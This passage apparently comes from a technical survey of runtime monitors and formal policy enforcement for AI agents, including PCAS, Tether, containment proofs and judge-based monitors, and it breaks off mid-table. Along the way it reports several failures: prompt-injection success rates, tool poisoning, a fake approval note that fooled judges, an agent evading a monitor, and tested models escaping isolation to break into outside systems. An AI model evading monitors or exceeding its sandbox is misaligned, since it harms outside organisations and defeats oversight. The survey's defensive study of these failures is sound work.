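The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, AgentSpec pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or tell the language model about the problem so it can plan again. If no rule applies, the call goes ahead, so the rules have to cover every dangerous call.

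The language is small because most of the logic is in conditions such as is_to_family_member, which are ordinary Python functions that a developer or a language model writes. Wang and colleagues define mathematically what a rule does, but they rely on tests to show that the conditions and the surrounding program work. If two rules apply to one call and require different actions, the monitor applies both, but the definition does not specify the order.

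The tests of AgentSpec covered three kinds of agent, including a simulated household robot and a self-driving car. For the robot, rules such as "stop if the agent pours liquid onto anything not on the list of things that may get wet" prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios in which a self-driving car had broken traffic rules or got stuck, the car with AgentSpec passed every run.

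Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe executions by an agent that writes and runs code. Their table lists 422 attempts to run code in response to risky instructions, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault it had been asked to produce. People then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. The developers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained, so the result is little evidence of how well AgentSpec would catch risks that nobody has described.

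OpenAI's o1 language model wrote a second set of rules after seeing a tenth of the code and robot examples. These rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining examples but only 71% of the robot hazards. They prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

### Proving the policy code, and asking a solver

VeriGuard (Miculicich et al., 2025) addresses the weak point in AgentSpec's conditions. A language model writes the policy as program code, and a verifier checks this code against a formal specification before the agent starts. While the agent runs, the monitor applies the verified code to each proposed action. In the money transfer example, verification could prove that is_to_family_member returns true only for account numbers on the family's list, but not that the list is correct or that the framework calls the function before every transfer.

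VIGIL uses temporal rules, which can refer to the order of events; for example, "no refund before an identity check." A solver decides whether each command complies with the rules. This makes the solver part of the trusted base, and like the drone's solver, it needs a time limit.

### PCAS: rules about what caused an action

The order of events isn't always enough to tell whether an action is safe. Suppose two agents share a task. One reads a secret file, then the other emails a customer about opening hours. A simple log shows the email after the secret was read, so a rule against emailing after reading secrets would block this harmless message, even though the second agent received nothing from the first.

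*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records causes instead. The monitor was first called PCAS, short for Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, and a later version of the paper renames it FORGE. It keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the second may depend on the first. For example, every message from a language model depends on all the messages that the model received.

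People write the rules in Datalog, in which a statement is true if everything to the right of the sign ":-" is true. This shortened policy forbids sending secrets to outsiders under the influence of untrusted text:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, s), Tainted(s).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, s), HasSecret(s).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
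```

The second and fourth lines are recursive, so they follow a chain of any length. Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside supplier, then a confidential file, and then tries to email an outsider. The supplier's document is untrusted input, and the email depends on it through the agent's messages, so the email is tainted. The email also depends on the confidential file. All three conditions in the last line are therefore true, and the monitor refuses to send the email. In the example of the two agents, no arrows lead from the secret file to the message about opening hours, so the rule allows the message.

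Datalog evaluation always ends with a verdict, and a denial overrides a permission. Palumbo and colleagues therefore argue that a forbidden action can never run if the monitor checks every relevant action and the graph faithfully describes events and their dependencies. An extra arrow can only make a policy like this one stricter, but a missing arrow may hide the secret. Their argument is based on the design and assumes that the code inserted into the agent framework records every event and that the Datalog engine works.

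*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that a first version raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models, and that no monitored run broke a rule. The 93% must therefore count something besides violations, such as unfinished tasks. The later version reports a wider set of tests. In a medical research system with several agents, the agents made 40 unapproved requests for drug data in 15 runs without the monitor. With the monitor they made none, and all the answers were still correct. The average cost of a run rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again.

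On simulated airline customer service tasks, the monitor raised the completion rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gain was largest for GPT-5.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with the monitor. Agents that received an explanation for a refusal often corrected their mistake. The median check took less than a millisecond.

Protection against planted instructions was more expensive. On the benchmark AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues tried two policies with an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In every case the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

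| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A language model preselects the tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| PCAS, rules about where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| PCAS, no important action after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Most users would probably not accept an agent that fails two thirds of its tasks. With the other PCAS policy, the agent completed a quarter fewer tasks than with the reminder alone. Some of the "successes" in the table are attempts that the monitor blocked. Without them, the two PCAS rates fall to 0.2% and 0.3%. The remaining successes involve the agent's final answer to the user, which did not pass through the monitor in this test.

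### Containment verification: a theorem about the framework

The guarantee for PCAS depends on the framework around it. *Containment Verification*, published in May 2026, makes the framework itself the object of the proof. As in the proof for the warehouse robot, the controller may send anything at all. Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a machine that moves from state to state. They write a step as

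s —a/e→ s′

A step begins when the AI sends an action a while the framework is in state s. The framework responds with an event e, such as reading a file, and is then in state s′. A refused action is also a step, but its event has no effect on the outside world. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable.

There are two such machines. The model M is short and abstract, so that people can judge whether it describes what they want. The implementation I contains the loops, records and early exits of the real framework. To connect them, one defines a relation R that pairs states of the model with states of the implementation, and a relation Q that does the same for events. Three conditions must hold:

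- **R1, the start.** The two initial states belong together: (s⁰_M, s⁰_I) ∈ R.
- **R2, every step.** Suppose (s_M, s_I) ∈ R and the implementation can make the step s_I —a/e_I→ s_I′. Then the model can make a step s_M —a/e_M→ s_M′ with the same action a, such that (s_M′, s_I′) ∈ R and (e_M, e_I) ∈ Q.
- **R3, safety.** For every such pair of steps, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) ⇒ Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′).

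If the model obeys Π_M for every possible sequence of actions and R1 to R3 hold, then by the theorem every step of the implementation obeys Π_I, regardless of which AI is connected to it.

The proof builds a matching run of the model for any run of the implementation. R1 pairs the two starting states, and R2 matches each implementation step in turn with a model step that uses the same action from the AI. The model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, so it obeys it in this run. R3 then carries this guarantee over to each step of the implementation.

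Suppose an agent may read only files in the folder /project, and the AI sends read("/home/anna/diary.txt"). The model allows only one response to this action, an event that does nothing. If the implementation could open the diary, that step would match no event in the model, so R2 would be false and the proof would fail.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. Their version has four kinds of action and three rules: the agent may read files only in its workspace, may call only approved tools, and must stop after a set number of steps. They wrote the framework's central loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which checked each path through the loop in about one to three seconds. Dafny then translated the verified loop into Python.

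Language models wrote most of the specification and the proof. Moon and Varshney worried that a model that had seen the code would write a specification that only described what the code did, which the code would satisfy whether or not it was safe. So they showed the model that wrote the safety property only the framework's interface and a template. For comparison, they also ran the process with the code visible to the model.

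In one test, an agent was allowed to read only documents on an approved list. The template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. Without access to the code, the model treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, so the property restricted it. With access, the model distinguished documents from tool calls and left the list of tool calls permanently empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because the list was empty, and nothing restricted the documents. Dafny accepted both versions, as did three automatic checks meant to catch empty or useless specifications. A person has to read such a specification and check whether each rule can ever block anything.

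A rule that refuses some actions may still allow too many. The theorem about PocketFlow uses a test of whether a path starts with the name of the workspace. If this test is a plain text comparison and someone writes the workspace as /data/work, then /data/workers/salaries.txt also passes, although it is outside the workspace.

The trusted base contains the policy, the relations R and Q, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the program that turns the language model's text into a typed action. Moon and Varshney tested the translated Python code with permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only the permitted ones. But no proof covers Python itself, the operating system or several parts of the program running at once.

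The theorem covers the framework's own events. It extends to effects on the outside world only under the assumption of effect exclusivity, which here means that all such effects pass through the verified loop. If one of the agent's tools can open a file directly from Python, the assumption is false, and the theorem does not cover what the tool does to that file.

The strength of the result also depends on how narrow the actions are. If one of the approved tools runs shell commands, the theorem guarantees that the agent calls only approved tools, but the agent can still do anything a shell command can. Moon and Varshney see this as a reason to design narrow interfaces. This is good advice for an agent that answers customers' questions, but a programming agent is much less useful if it can't run programs.

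### Tether: running the command before allowing it

Tether is a monitor for agents that do use a shell. Sistla and colleagues don't try to predict a command's effects from its text. They run the command in isolation and observe what it does:

1. Tether starts the command on a temporary layer over the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracing program records the system calls, which are the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or use the network.
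3. Tether translates these records into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and uploadNet.
4. The monitor checks the actions against the policy. If it allows all of them, Tether copies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

Tether holds a command's changes in a temporary layer where the program can still read them, so the program can usually continue without waiting. A network request can't be undone once sent, so a local proxy holds each one until the monitor has checked everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it.

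### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Tether gives each file a security label. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues use, the confidentiality labels are Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Here σ(f) is the label of file f, and ⊔ gives the higher of two labels.

In their main example, servers.csv is a company's inventory, with the label Sensitive, and report.txt is a harmless status report. A rule allows the upload of a file only if its label is Public. The agent proposes three commands:

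| Command | σ(report.txt) before the command | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt to api.github.com | Public | allow |
| Copy servers.csv over report.txt | Public | allow |
| Upload report.txt to api.github.com | Sensitive | refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check of the text alone could not tell them apart. Tether can distinguish them because copying a file also copies its label. After the second command, σ(report.txt) is the higher of σ(servers.csv) and the folder's label, so the report is Sensitive. If the agent had first copied the inventory through five other files, each copy would have received the label, and the same rule would have blocked the upload. A different report, copied from a public template, would still be Public.

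Information can also pass through the agent's own memory, since it can read a file and write down the contents later. Tether therefore gives the agent a label T as well. When the agent reads file f, the label becomes

T′ = T ⊔ σ(f)

When the agent writes to a file, the file's label rises to at least T. The complete policy checks both T and the file's label before an upload. None of the eleven actions lowers T. If the agent in the example runs a check on the inventory and the result appears on its screen, Tether treats the agent as having seen the inventory, and the agent can no longer upload even the harmless report to an outside site. It would have to upload the report before running the check. Sistla and colleagues say they could add an action that lowers a label, but somebody would then have to decide when that is safe.

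### What Lean proves about Tether

The policy language is part of Lean, and Lean also runs the policy. People can therefore prove things about the same code that checks each command, whereas Cedar's developers have to compare a Lean model with separate production code. Running the policy in Lean is slower, and Sistla and colleagues suggest Cedar's approach for heavier use.

Some of their theorems hold for every policy. For example, adding a permissive rule can't override another rule's denial, and a refused action leaves all labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests, which hold for every starting state and every sequence of actions, however long.

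One property is that Secret data never reaches the agent. For the label T, the argument is a short induction. Suppose T is at most Sensitive at the start. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network can change T, and the policy allows these actions only if the resource's label is at most Sensitive. The new T is the higher of the old T and the resource's label, so it never becomes Secret. A language model wrote the proofs of these properties, and Lean checked them. If a property is false, the model instead looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it.

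All these proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't show whether Tether infers the right actions from the system calls. To test this, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried out each operation in a randomly chosen way, and compared the results. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs. Ten tasks is a small sample, but each success revealed a particular gap in the tracing that the developers could close.

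When the system calls don't reveal where data went, Tether treats any file a program writes as containing data from the files it read earlier. This avoids missed flows but causes false alarms.

Tether's trusted base is large. Besides Lean, it includes the tracing layer, the software for the temporary files, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Linux, which has no proof comparable to seL4's.

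### What the 100% covers

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. In some runs the agent only did its ordinary task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command. They tried Auto Mode with its usual rules and also with Tether's policy written into its instructions:

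| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Ordinary runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether's 74 false alarms weren't all mistakes. In 50, the agent had changed a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it had contacted a site the task didn't mention. The other 17 involved programs that opened confidential files, for instance while searching the whole disk. Even so, a company that gave its agents 1,000 ordinary tasks a day would have to deal with about 47 blocked runs, and real attacks would probably be far rarer.

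The 344 harmful runs include only those whose actions Tether can trace. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that they couldn't replay, runs with background processes or databases, and harm that depends on meaning, such as a malicious change to a program the agent is allowed to edit. In their analysis of the runs outside the main test, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required someone to judge the content. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, used background processes or databases. A stricter policy can detect such processes and databases and block them or ask the user, but it would also stop ordinary work that needs a database.

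So the 100% isn't the share of all attacks in the benchmarks. The comparison with Auto Mode is also less one-sided than it looks in the table, because a language model may be able to judge the meaning of a change, and the test left out the cases where that ability matters most.

The policy also has an advantage because its developers ran it on benchmark traces and changed rules that worked badly. They set each task's labels and permitted sites from the description of the ordinary task, without using the harmful one. If the 344 runs were a fresh random sample, a perfect score would suggest with 95% confidence that Tether misses fewer than 0.9% of such attacks. They aren't, so testing the unchanged policy on a new benchmark would provide much better evidence.

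### Policy engines in commercial products

Several companies released policy engines for agents in 2026. In August, Amazon Web Services introduced Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. In October it added Strands Box, which runs an agent in a restricted environment and uses Dogwood to control the agent's shell, Python programs and network requests. NVIDIA described OpenShell in September. It limits which files an agent can use and which sites each program can contact.

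Sistla and colleagues wrote the upload example in each of these systems. Most of them work at Google or Google DeepMind, so they are comparing their own monitor with other companies' products.

| Engine | What its rules can refer to | Can it refuse only the second upload? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | files, sites and programs | no |
| Cedar alone | the present request | no, unless the surrounding program keeps the history |
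| Dogwood | the present request and a log of earlier calls | yes, if a rule describes how the data got there |
| Strands Box with Dogwood | the same, and files that its shell commands read or wrote | yes, with the same condition |

Dogwood keeps a log but no labels. A rule that detects one copy doesn't detect two copies in a row, so each length needs its own rule. With m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, or 120 for three kinds and chains of up to four. One broad rule could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports. The log also covers only a limited period, 24 hours by default.

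The products have strengths that the example doesn't show. Dogwood and Strands Box refuse any action that no rule permits, while Tether's test policy allows it. Restricting the shell also makes the effects of commands easier to know, which is close to what Moon and Varshney recommend. But because of this restriction, Sistla and colleagues couldn't run Strands Box on their benchmarks, whose tasks need arbitrary Linux programs. The table is therefore based on an analysis of the rule languages, and nobody has yet published a test comparing these engines with Tether on the same tasks.

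The products' proofs are also narrower. Cedar's theorems are proved in Lean, and OpenShell can use the solver Z3 to check whether one policy permits only what another permits. Both the theorems and the checks concern single actions. According to Sistla and colleagues, neither Dogwood nor Strands Box can prove a property of whole runs, such as "Secret data never reaches the agent".

Some of the best-known coding agents instead use a language model as the judge, in features such as Claude Code's Auto Mode and Auto-review for OpenAI's Codex. Users don't have to provide formal rules for these judges, which makes them much easier to adopt.

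### Proof-carrying contracts

A monitor that works out the effects of a command has to be nearly as complicated as the commands it checks. Proof-carrying contracts, proposed in October 2026, shift this work to the agent, which supplies a proof that its action obeys the contract. The monitor only checks the proof, much as Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested for dangerous machines.

Suppose a customer-service agent may refund at most $500 in total, and it writes this script for a list of no more than 20 orders:

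```
total = 0
for each order in the list:
    r = min(order.price, 25)
    pay(r)
    total = total + r
```

The agent sends the script with a claim that after i orders, the total is at most 25i dollars. The monitor first checks that the claim is true at the start, when i and the total are both 0. It then checks that the claim stays true after each order, which adds at most 25 to the total and 1 to i. Finally, it checks that i is at most 20 at the end, so the total is at most 25 × 20 = 500 dollars. The monitor can then approve the whole script. A monitor that only counted payments could also enforce the limit, but it might have to stop a badly written script halfway, after some customers had received their money and others hadn't.

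Here the monitor could easily have found the claim on its own, but finding one for a long program can take great skill. If the agent finds no proof, the monitor refuses the script, even if it is harmless. The monitor also needs a limit on the length of proofs, or an agent could keep it checking indefinitely.

The proof covers the script and assumes that pay(r) moves exactly r dollars once. If the payment service doesn't answer in time and the software behind pay sends the request again, a customer may receive the money twice. The company could then pay out more than $500 even though the proof is correct. To rule this out, someone has to verify the payment tool or include its failures in the contract.

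## 2026: what limits forcing every output through a checker

### Effects that do not pass the monitor

Every proof about a monitor assumes some form of complete mediation, such as effect exclusivity in Moon and Varshney's theorem. In practice, the people who run an agent often don't know all the ways it can affect the world.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not applied its production safeguards to these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.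 Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that an internet connection was open by mistake. These incidents show that complete mediation can fail even at companies with large security budgets. Neither report describes a verified monitor on the routes the agents used, so the incidents are not evidence against such monitors, and they do not show that one would have helped.

The best remedy is to make any route that bypasses the monitor useless. For example, a company can give the password for its payment service only to the monitor, so that payment requests sent any other way fail. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalize this by proposing that an action take effect only with a permit for exactly that action. They acknowledge that their specification can't rule out a second route to the same effect.

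Permits don't protect outside organisations, because their systems will accept requests that never passed the monitor. To protect them, a company has to restrict the agent's network access. OpenAI reports that it has since built controls meant to prevent a break-in at one service from giving internet access by itself. Anthropic lists two precautions that would have helped: testing every internet path before an evaluation begins and watching the logs while it runs.

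An approved tool can also have effects that the monitor doesn't check. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools. Of these servers, 7.2% had ordinary security flaws, and 5.5% showed tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains planted instructions for the agent. A monitor that checks only a tool's name and arguments can't detect what a flawed tool does afterwards. The remedy is to isolate the tool and check its effects too, as Tether does for the commands it can trace.

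### Rules that depend on meaning

Even a monitor that receives every command can't enforce every rule exactly. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, explains why with an assistant that sends email and moves money under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- It never sends one recipient more than a fixed amount per day.
- It sends nothing after the user has withdrawn its access.

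A program can check the second and third rules exactly if it has the command, a record of earlier events and a reliable clock. For such rules, Ray finds nearly the same limit on enforcement as Basin and colleagues. When at least one run obeys a rule, a monitor that must decide before each command takes effect can enforce the rule if and only if it is a safety property and a program can always tell whether the commands so far obey it. Allowing the monitor to replace commands as well does not let it enforce any more rules, though it may let more useful work through.

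The first rule is harder because the monitor must decide whether a text contains personal data. A program can easily find a card number, but "the tenant on the second floor who had the operation" may identify someone without a name or a number. Designers usually leave this decision to a trained classifier or a language model, which misses some violations and refuses some lawful commands.

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 commands, of which 10 are violations. The judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly refuses 2% of lawful commands:

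| | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 violations | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 lawful commands | about 200 | about 9,790 |

On average, one of the ten violations gets through, and only 9 of about 209 refusals, or 4%, are correct. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Judges usually give each command a score, and the designer chooses the score at which the monitor refuses. A stricter threshold catches more violations but also refuses more lawful commands. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to describe the best possible trade-off. If I is the information available about a command, the monitor should calculate

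P(I | violation) / P(I | lawful)

and refuse the commands with the highest ratios, going down the list until it misses no more violations than the designer will tolerate. No other method that uses the same information can refuse fewer lawful commands at that miss rate. Real judges don't know these probabilities exactly, so they do worse.

Better information can improve the trade-off. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction behind one call came from the user and the instruction behind the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance. When the judges were also given the source of the instruction, a language model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 97% of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56%, and one with half a billion in 50%. A monitor that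 keeps a reliable record of where each instruction came from, as PCAS does, can distinguish such calls exactly, without a judge. Where the rule allows it, checking origin instead of meaning is often the best remedy.

Where a judge is unavoidable, designers can run it on known violations and set its threshold to guarantee statistically that the expected miss rate on new ones stays below a limit. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 instructions from the benchmark AgentDojo, of which 35 described attacks. With a limit of 5%, every judge's threshold was so strict that it refused everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because each threshold was based on half of the attacks (17 or 18), and the method requires at least 19 to guarantee 5%, even for a judge that catches them all. With a limit of 10%, a judge based on Google's Gemma 2 missed 1% of the attacks but refused 78% of the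 harmless instructions.

The guarantee also assumes that new violations resemble known ones, but an attacker can make sure they don't. Ray added a short note to the text the judges read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the share of missed attacks rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

### Rulesets with counters

Rules that a monitor can enforce exactly may be impossible to analyse in advance. Suppose a ruleset keeps two counters that commands can raise or lower and that the rules can compare with zero. The monitor can enforce it easily, because each command needs only a simple calculation. But Ray shows that no program can decide, for every such ruleset, whether the monitor will ever refuse a command.

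The proof relies on Marvin Minsky's discovery that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. One can therefore translate any computer program into a ruleset in which each command performs one step and the monitor refuses a command only if the program halts. A tool that could determine whether the monitor ever refuses a command under this ruleset could also determine whether the program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. So no tool can warn authors about every rule that never has any effect.

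Most spending limits avoid this problem because their counters only go up. Ray proves that a program can analyse rulesets that keep a separate, never-decreasing total for each recipient and compare it only with fixed numbers. If the limit is $500, the analysis can treat all totals above $500 alike, which leaves a finite number of cases. It needs to consider only one recipient, since paying one never changes another's total. The known methods may still take exponentially long in the worst case. The proof doesn't cover rules that subtract refunds from the total, but an author can often count payments and refunds separately and give each its own limit.

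### Combining uncertain judgements

When an agent handles the same data in several steps, the monitor may have to combine several uncertain judgements. The June 2026 paper *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* shows how to calculate an upper limit on the chance of a violation without assuming that errors are independent.

In its main example, an agent removes confidential passages from file A, combines the result with file B and wants to send it to an outside company. File A is confidential with a probability of 90% and file B with 20%, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these facts were independent, the chance of a leak would be

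0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%.

In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is confidential, and B is confidential only on other occasions. The chance of a leak is then 10% + 20% = 30%. If the company refuses anything with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence will wrongly allow this command.

The difference can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, both attempts may still fail 10% of the time, because a tool that overlooks a name once will probably overlook it again. If the failures were independent, the rate would be only 1%.

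A monitor can also go wrong by turning each probability into a yes or no too early. Suppose a judge gives one message a 45% chance of mentioning a secret customer and another message a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor treats both as harmless, although the chance that at least one of them mentions the customer could be as high as 70%.

Calculating the exact worst-case risk takes time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. The monitor therefore uses an approximation that considers facts only singly and in pairs, and never underestimates the risk. In tests on recorded agent runs, it refused every command whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, and at least 98% of the commands it refused were in fact above the limit. In one test, a monitor with a fixed threshold for each fact caught only 72% of the commands above the limit.

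These tests used random numbers as error rates and treated the exact worst-case calculation as the correct answer, so they show that the approximation is accurate, but not how many real leaks the monitor would prevent. They also left out the more complicated runs. In a long run, the upper limit can rise to 100%, which makes it useless. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being confidential, the worst-case chance that the result contains confidential data is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent.

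Combining the judges' error rates correctly doesn't improve the judges. The method also assumes that attackers can't influence those rates, and Ray's experiment with the false approval note gives good reason to doubt this for any judge that reads text from outside.

### Text that people read

Many of a language model's outputs are answers to people, and any harm comes from their content. The command show_message puts text on a screen, and a monitor can model that effect exactly. But whether the text hurts anyone depends on whether it is true, who reads it and what they do next. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be good advice for an adult but dangerous for a small child.

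Exact rules work if the agent has little freedom in what it writes. A parcel company could let its agent choose from a list of approved sentences and fill in dates from the delivery database. The monitor would check the sentence against the list and the date against the database. This works well for parcel tracking, but it would make a tutor or medical assistant nearly useless.

In open conversation, designers have to rely on a fallible judge or on human reviewers, who are slower and also make mistakes. Ray cites a separate 2023 result by Glukhov and colleagues that censoring text by its meaning is undecidable. Even a good judge of single answers can miss harm that builds up over a conversation, for instance when someone splits a dangerous question into ten harmless ones.

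### Several monitors that change commands

Schneider showed that two monitors in series enforce both of their rules, but this result applies to monitors that only allow or halt. It can fail when one of the monitors changes a command. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows this with an agent that reorders stock.

One monitor checks the agent's data and replaces a faulty price with a trusted one. Another checks whether the agent is authorized to place an order of that value. In one case, the order was worth 31.06 at the faulty price and the limit was 35.54, so the second monitor approved it. At the corrected price, the order was worth 40.02. If both monitors check only the original command, the corrected order goes out above the limit without either monitor rejecting it.

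This happened in 239 of 10,164 decisions in one simulation. Besanson deliberately set each limit between the faulty and the corrected value, so the simulation shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in a real company.

The sequence of corrections matters too. Suppose the agent orders 100 items at a recorded price of $1, the true price is $2, and a third monitor reduces any order that exceeds the budget of $150. If the data monitor runs first, the order's total rises to $200 and the budget monitor cuts it to 75 items. If the budget monitor runs first, it leaves the $100 order unchanged. The data monitor then corrects the price, and the company spends $200.

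Besanson compared both orders of applying the two corrections on 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets, and found different results in 86. The figure applies only to these two kinds of correction. Two monitors that correct unrelated parts of a command wouldn't interfere with each other.

The remedy is to make all corrections first, recalculate every value that depends on them, and then have every monitor check the final command. In 30 repetitions of Besanson's simulations, no command that passed this final check broke a rule. The proof assumes that the corrections end, which isn't always true. On the warehouse ramp, one monitor might lower the robot's speed to 0.25 m/s because a person is near, while another raises it to 0.4 m/s because of the slope, and the two could keep reversing each other forever. A designer can limit the number of corrections and use the fallback if the command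 still fails, but it must be safe on a slope.

A designer might instead add the monitors' verdicts into a score, but then a command can pass even if one monitor refuses it. If each of three monitors adds one point by approving and a command needs two points, two approvals are enough. Each monitor keeps its veto only if the command needs more than two points.

Corrections can also spread errors. Besanson's data monitor replaces faulty prices with trusted prices from earlier data that passed its checks. If a wrong but plausible price passes, it may later replace another faulty price. In the simulation of daily orders, this happened about 15 times per run on average. When the monitor trusted a price only after three consecutive consistent readings, the average fell to 0.2. Adding more monitors would have caught the plausible wrong price only if one of them could recognise it.

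### When the state changes after the check

Besanson's proof also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the final check and the moment the command takes effect. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) examines what happens without this assumption. For example, an agent tries to transfer money from a shared account, and the monitor approves the transfer because the balance is high enough. Before the transfer goes through, another transaction takes money out of the account, so the transfer now breaks a rule that it obeyed when the monitor checked it.

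Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Fernandez proves that no ruleset, however sophisticated, can rule it out if the check and the effect are separate steps and other programs can act between them. The proof constructs a sequence of three events:

1. The monitor allows the command.
2. Another program changes the state so that the rules no longer permit the command.
3. The command takes effect.

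The monitor can't catch a state change that happens after it checks a command but before the command takes effect. The check and the effect must therefore form one indivisible step, unless nothing else can change the state between them.

Asking a person for approval lengthens the time between the check and the action. If an agent requests a payment at 9 a.m. and a manager approves it at 5 p.m., the balance may have changed. Fernandez shows that the system must check the rules again when it acts on the approval, and must do so in the same step as the payment.

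Research on this error in language-model agents has only just begun. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study, and used 66 realistic tasks. It combined three remedies: rewording the prompt, watching for changes in the state, and fusing separate tool calls into one. This reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agent's runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only one other paper on the subject, which found the same error in ten open-source agents that use web browsers, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

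Engineers have long had a good remedy for this in databases. A transaction can check the balance and withdraw the money in one step. A command can also carry a condition, such as "pay $100 if the account record is still version 17", so that the bank refuses the payment if the record has changed since the check.

Two proposals from 2026 tie an agent's command to the checker's verdict on it. *Faramesh* (2026) converts each command into a standard form and calculates a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the command. A command may take effect only if an earlier record permits it. This prevents an agent from getting one command approved and running another, but the permit alone doesn't show that the balance is still the same.

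Wu and colleagues go further by using a permit that covers one exact command and works only once. The system must recheck current conditions when the agent uses the permit, and this check, the use of the permit and the command's effect must form one indivisible step. In each of 100 trials of a prototype for money transfers, 32 attempts to use the same permit ran at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. The prototype kept its permits in one program's memory. Preventing reuse would be harder for a bank with several data centres, because two centres might accept the same permit before exchanging messages. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, don't claim that their prototype is ready for production.

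Some states can't be locked. An agent can't stop a shop from changing its website, and a robot can't make a person stand still. The rules then have to allow for changes during the interval, as the robot's stopping rule does with the distance vε. A shopping agent could similarly set a maximum price, if the shop accepts such orders.

### Delay, refused work and upkeep

Exact rules add little delay, typically less than a millisecond per check in PCAS. The probabilistic check in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* took 221 milliseconds on average for one set of agent runs and 303 for another. It took 1,927 milliseconds for an analysis of cryptographic software, in which the facts depended on each other in more complicated ways. An office agent that makes 200 tool calls an hour would lose only 44 seconds to checks of 221 milliseconds. The warehouse robot couldn't use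 them, since it needs a verdict every tenth of a second.

Refusing lawful work can cost much more than delay. Ray ran a small language-model agent through 949 simulated episodes without a monitor, and again with each of two judges:

| Judge | Calls refused | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
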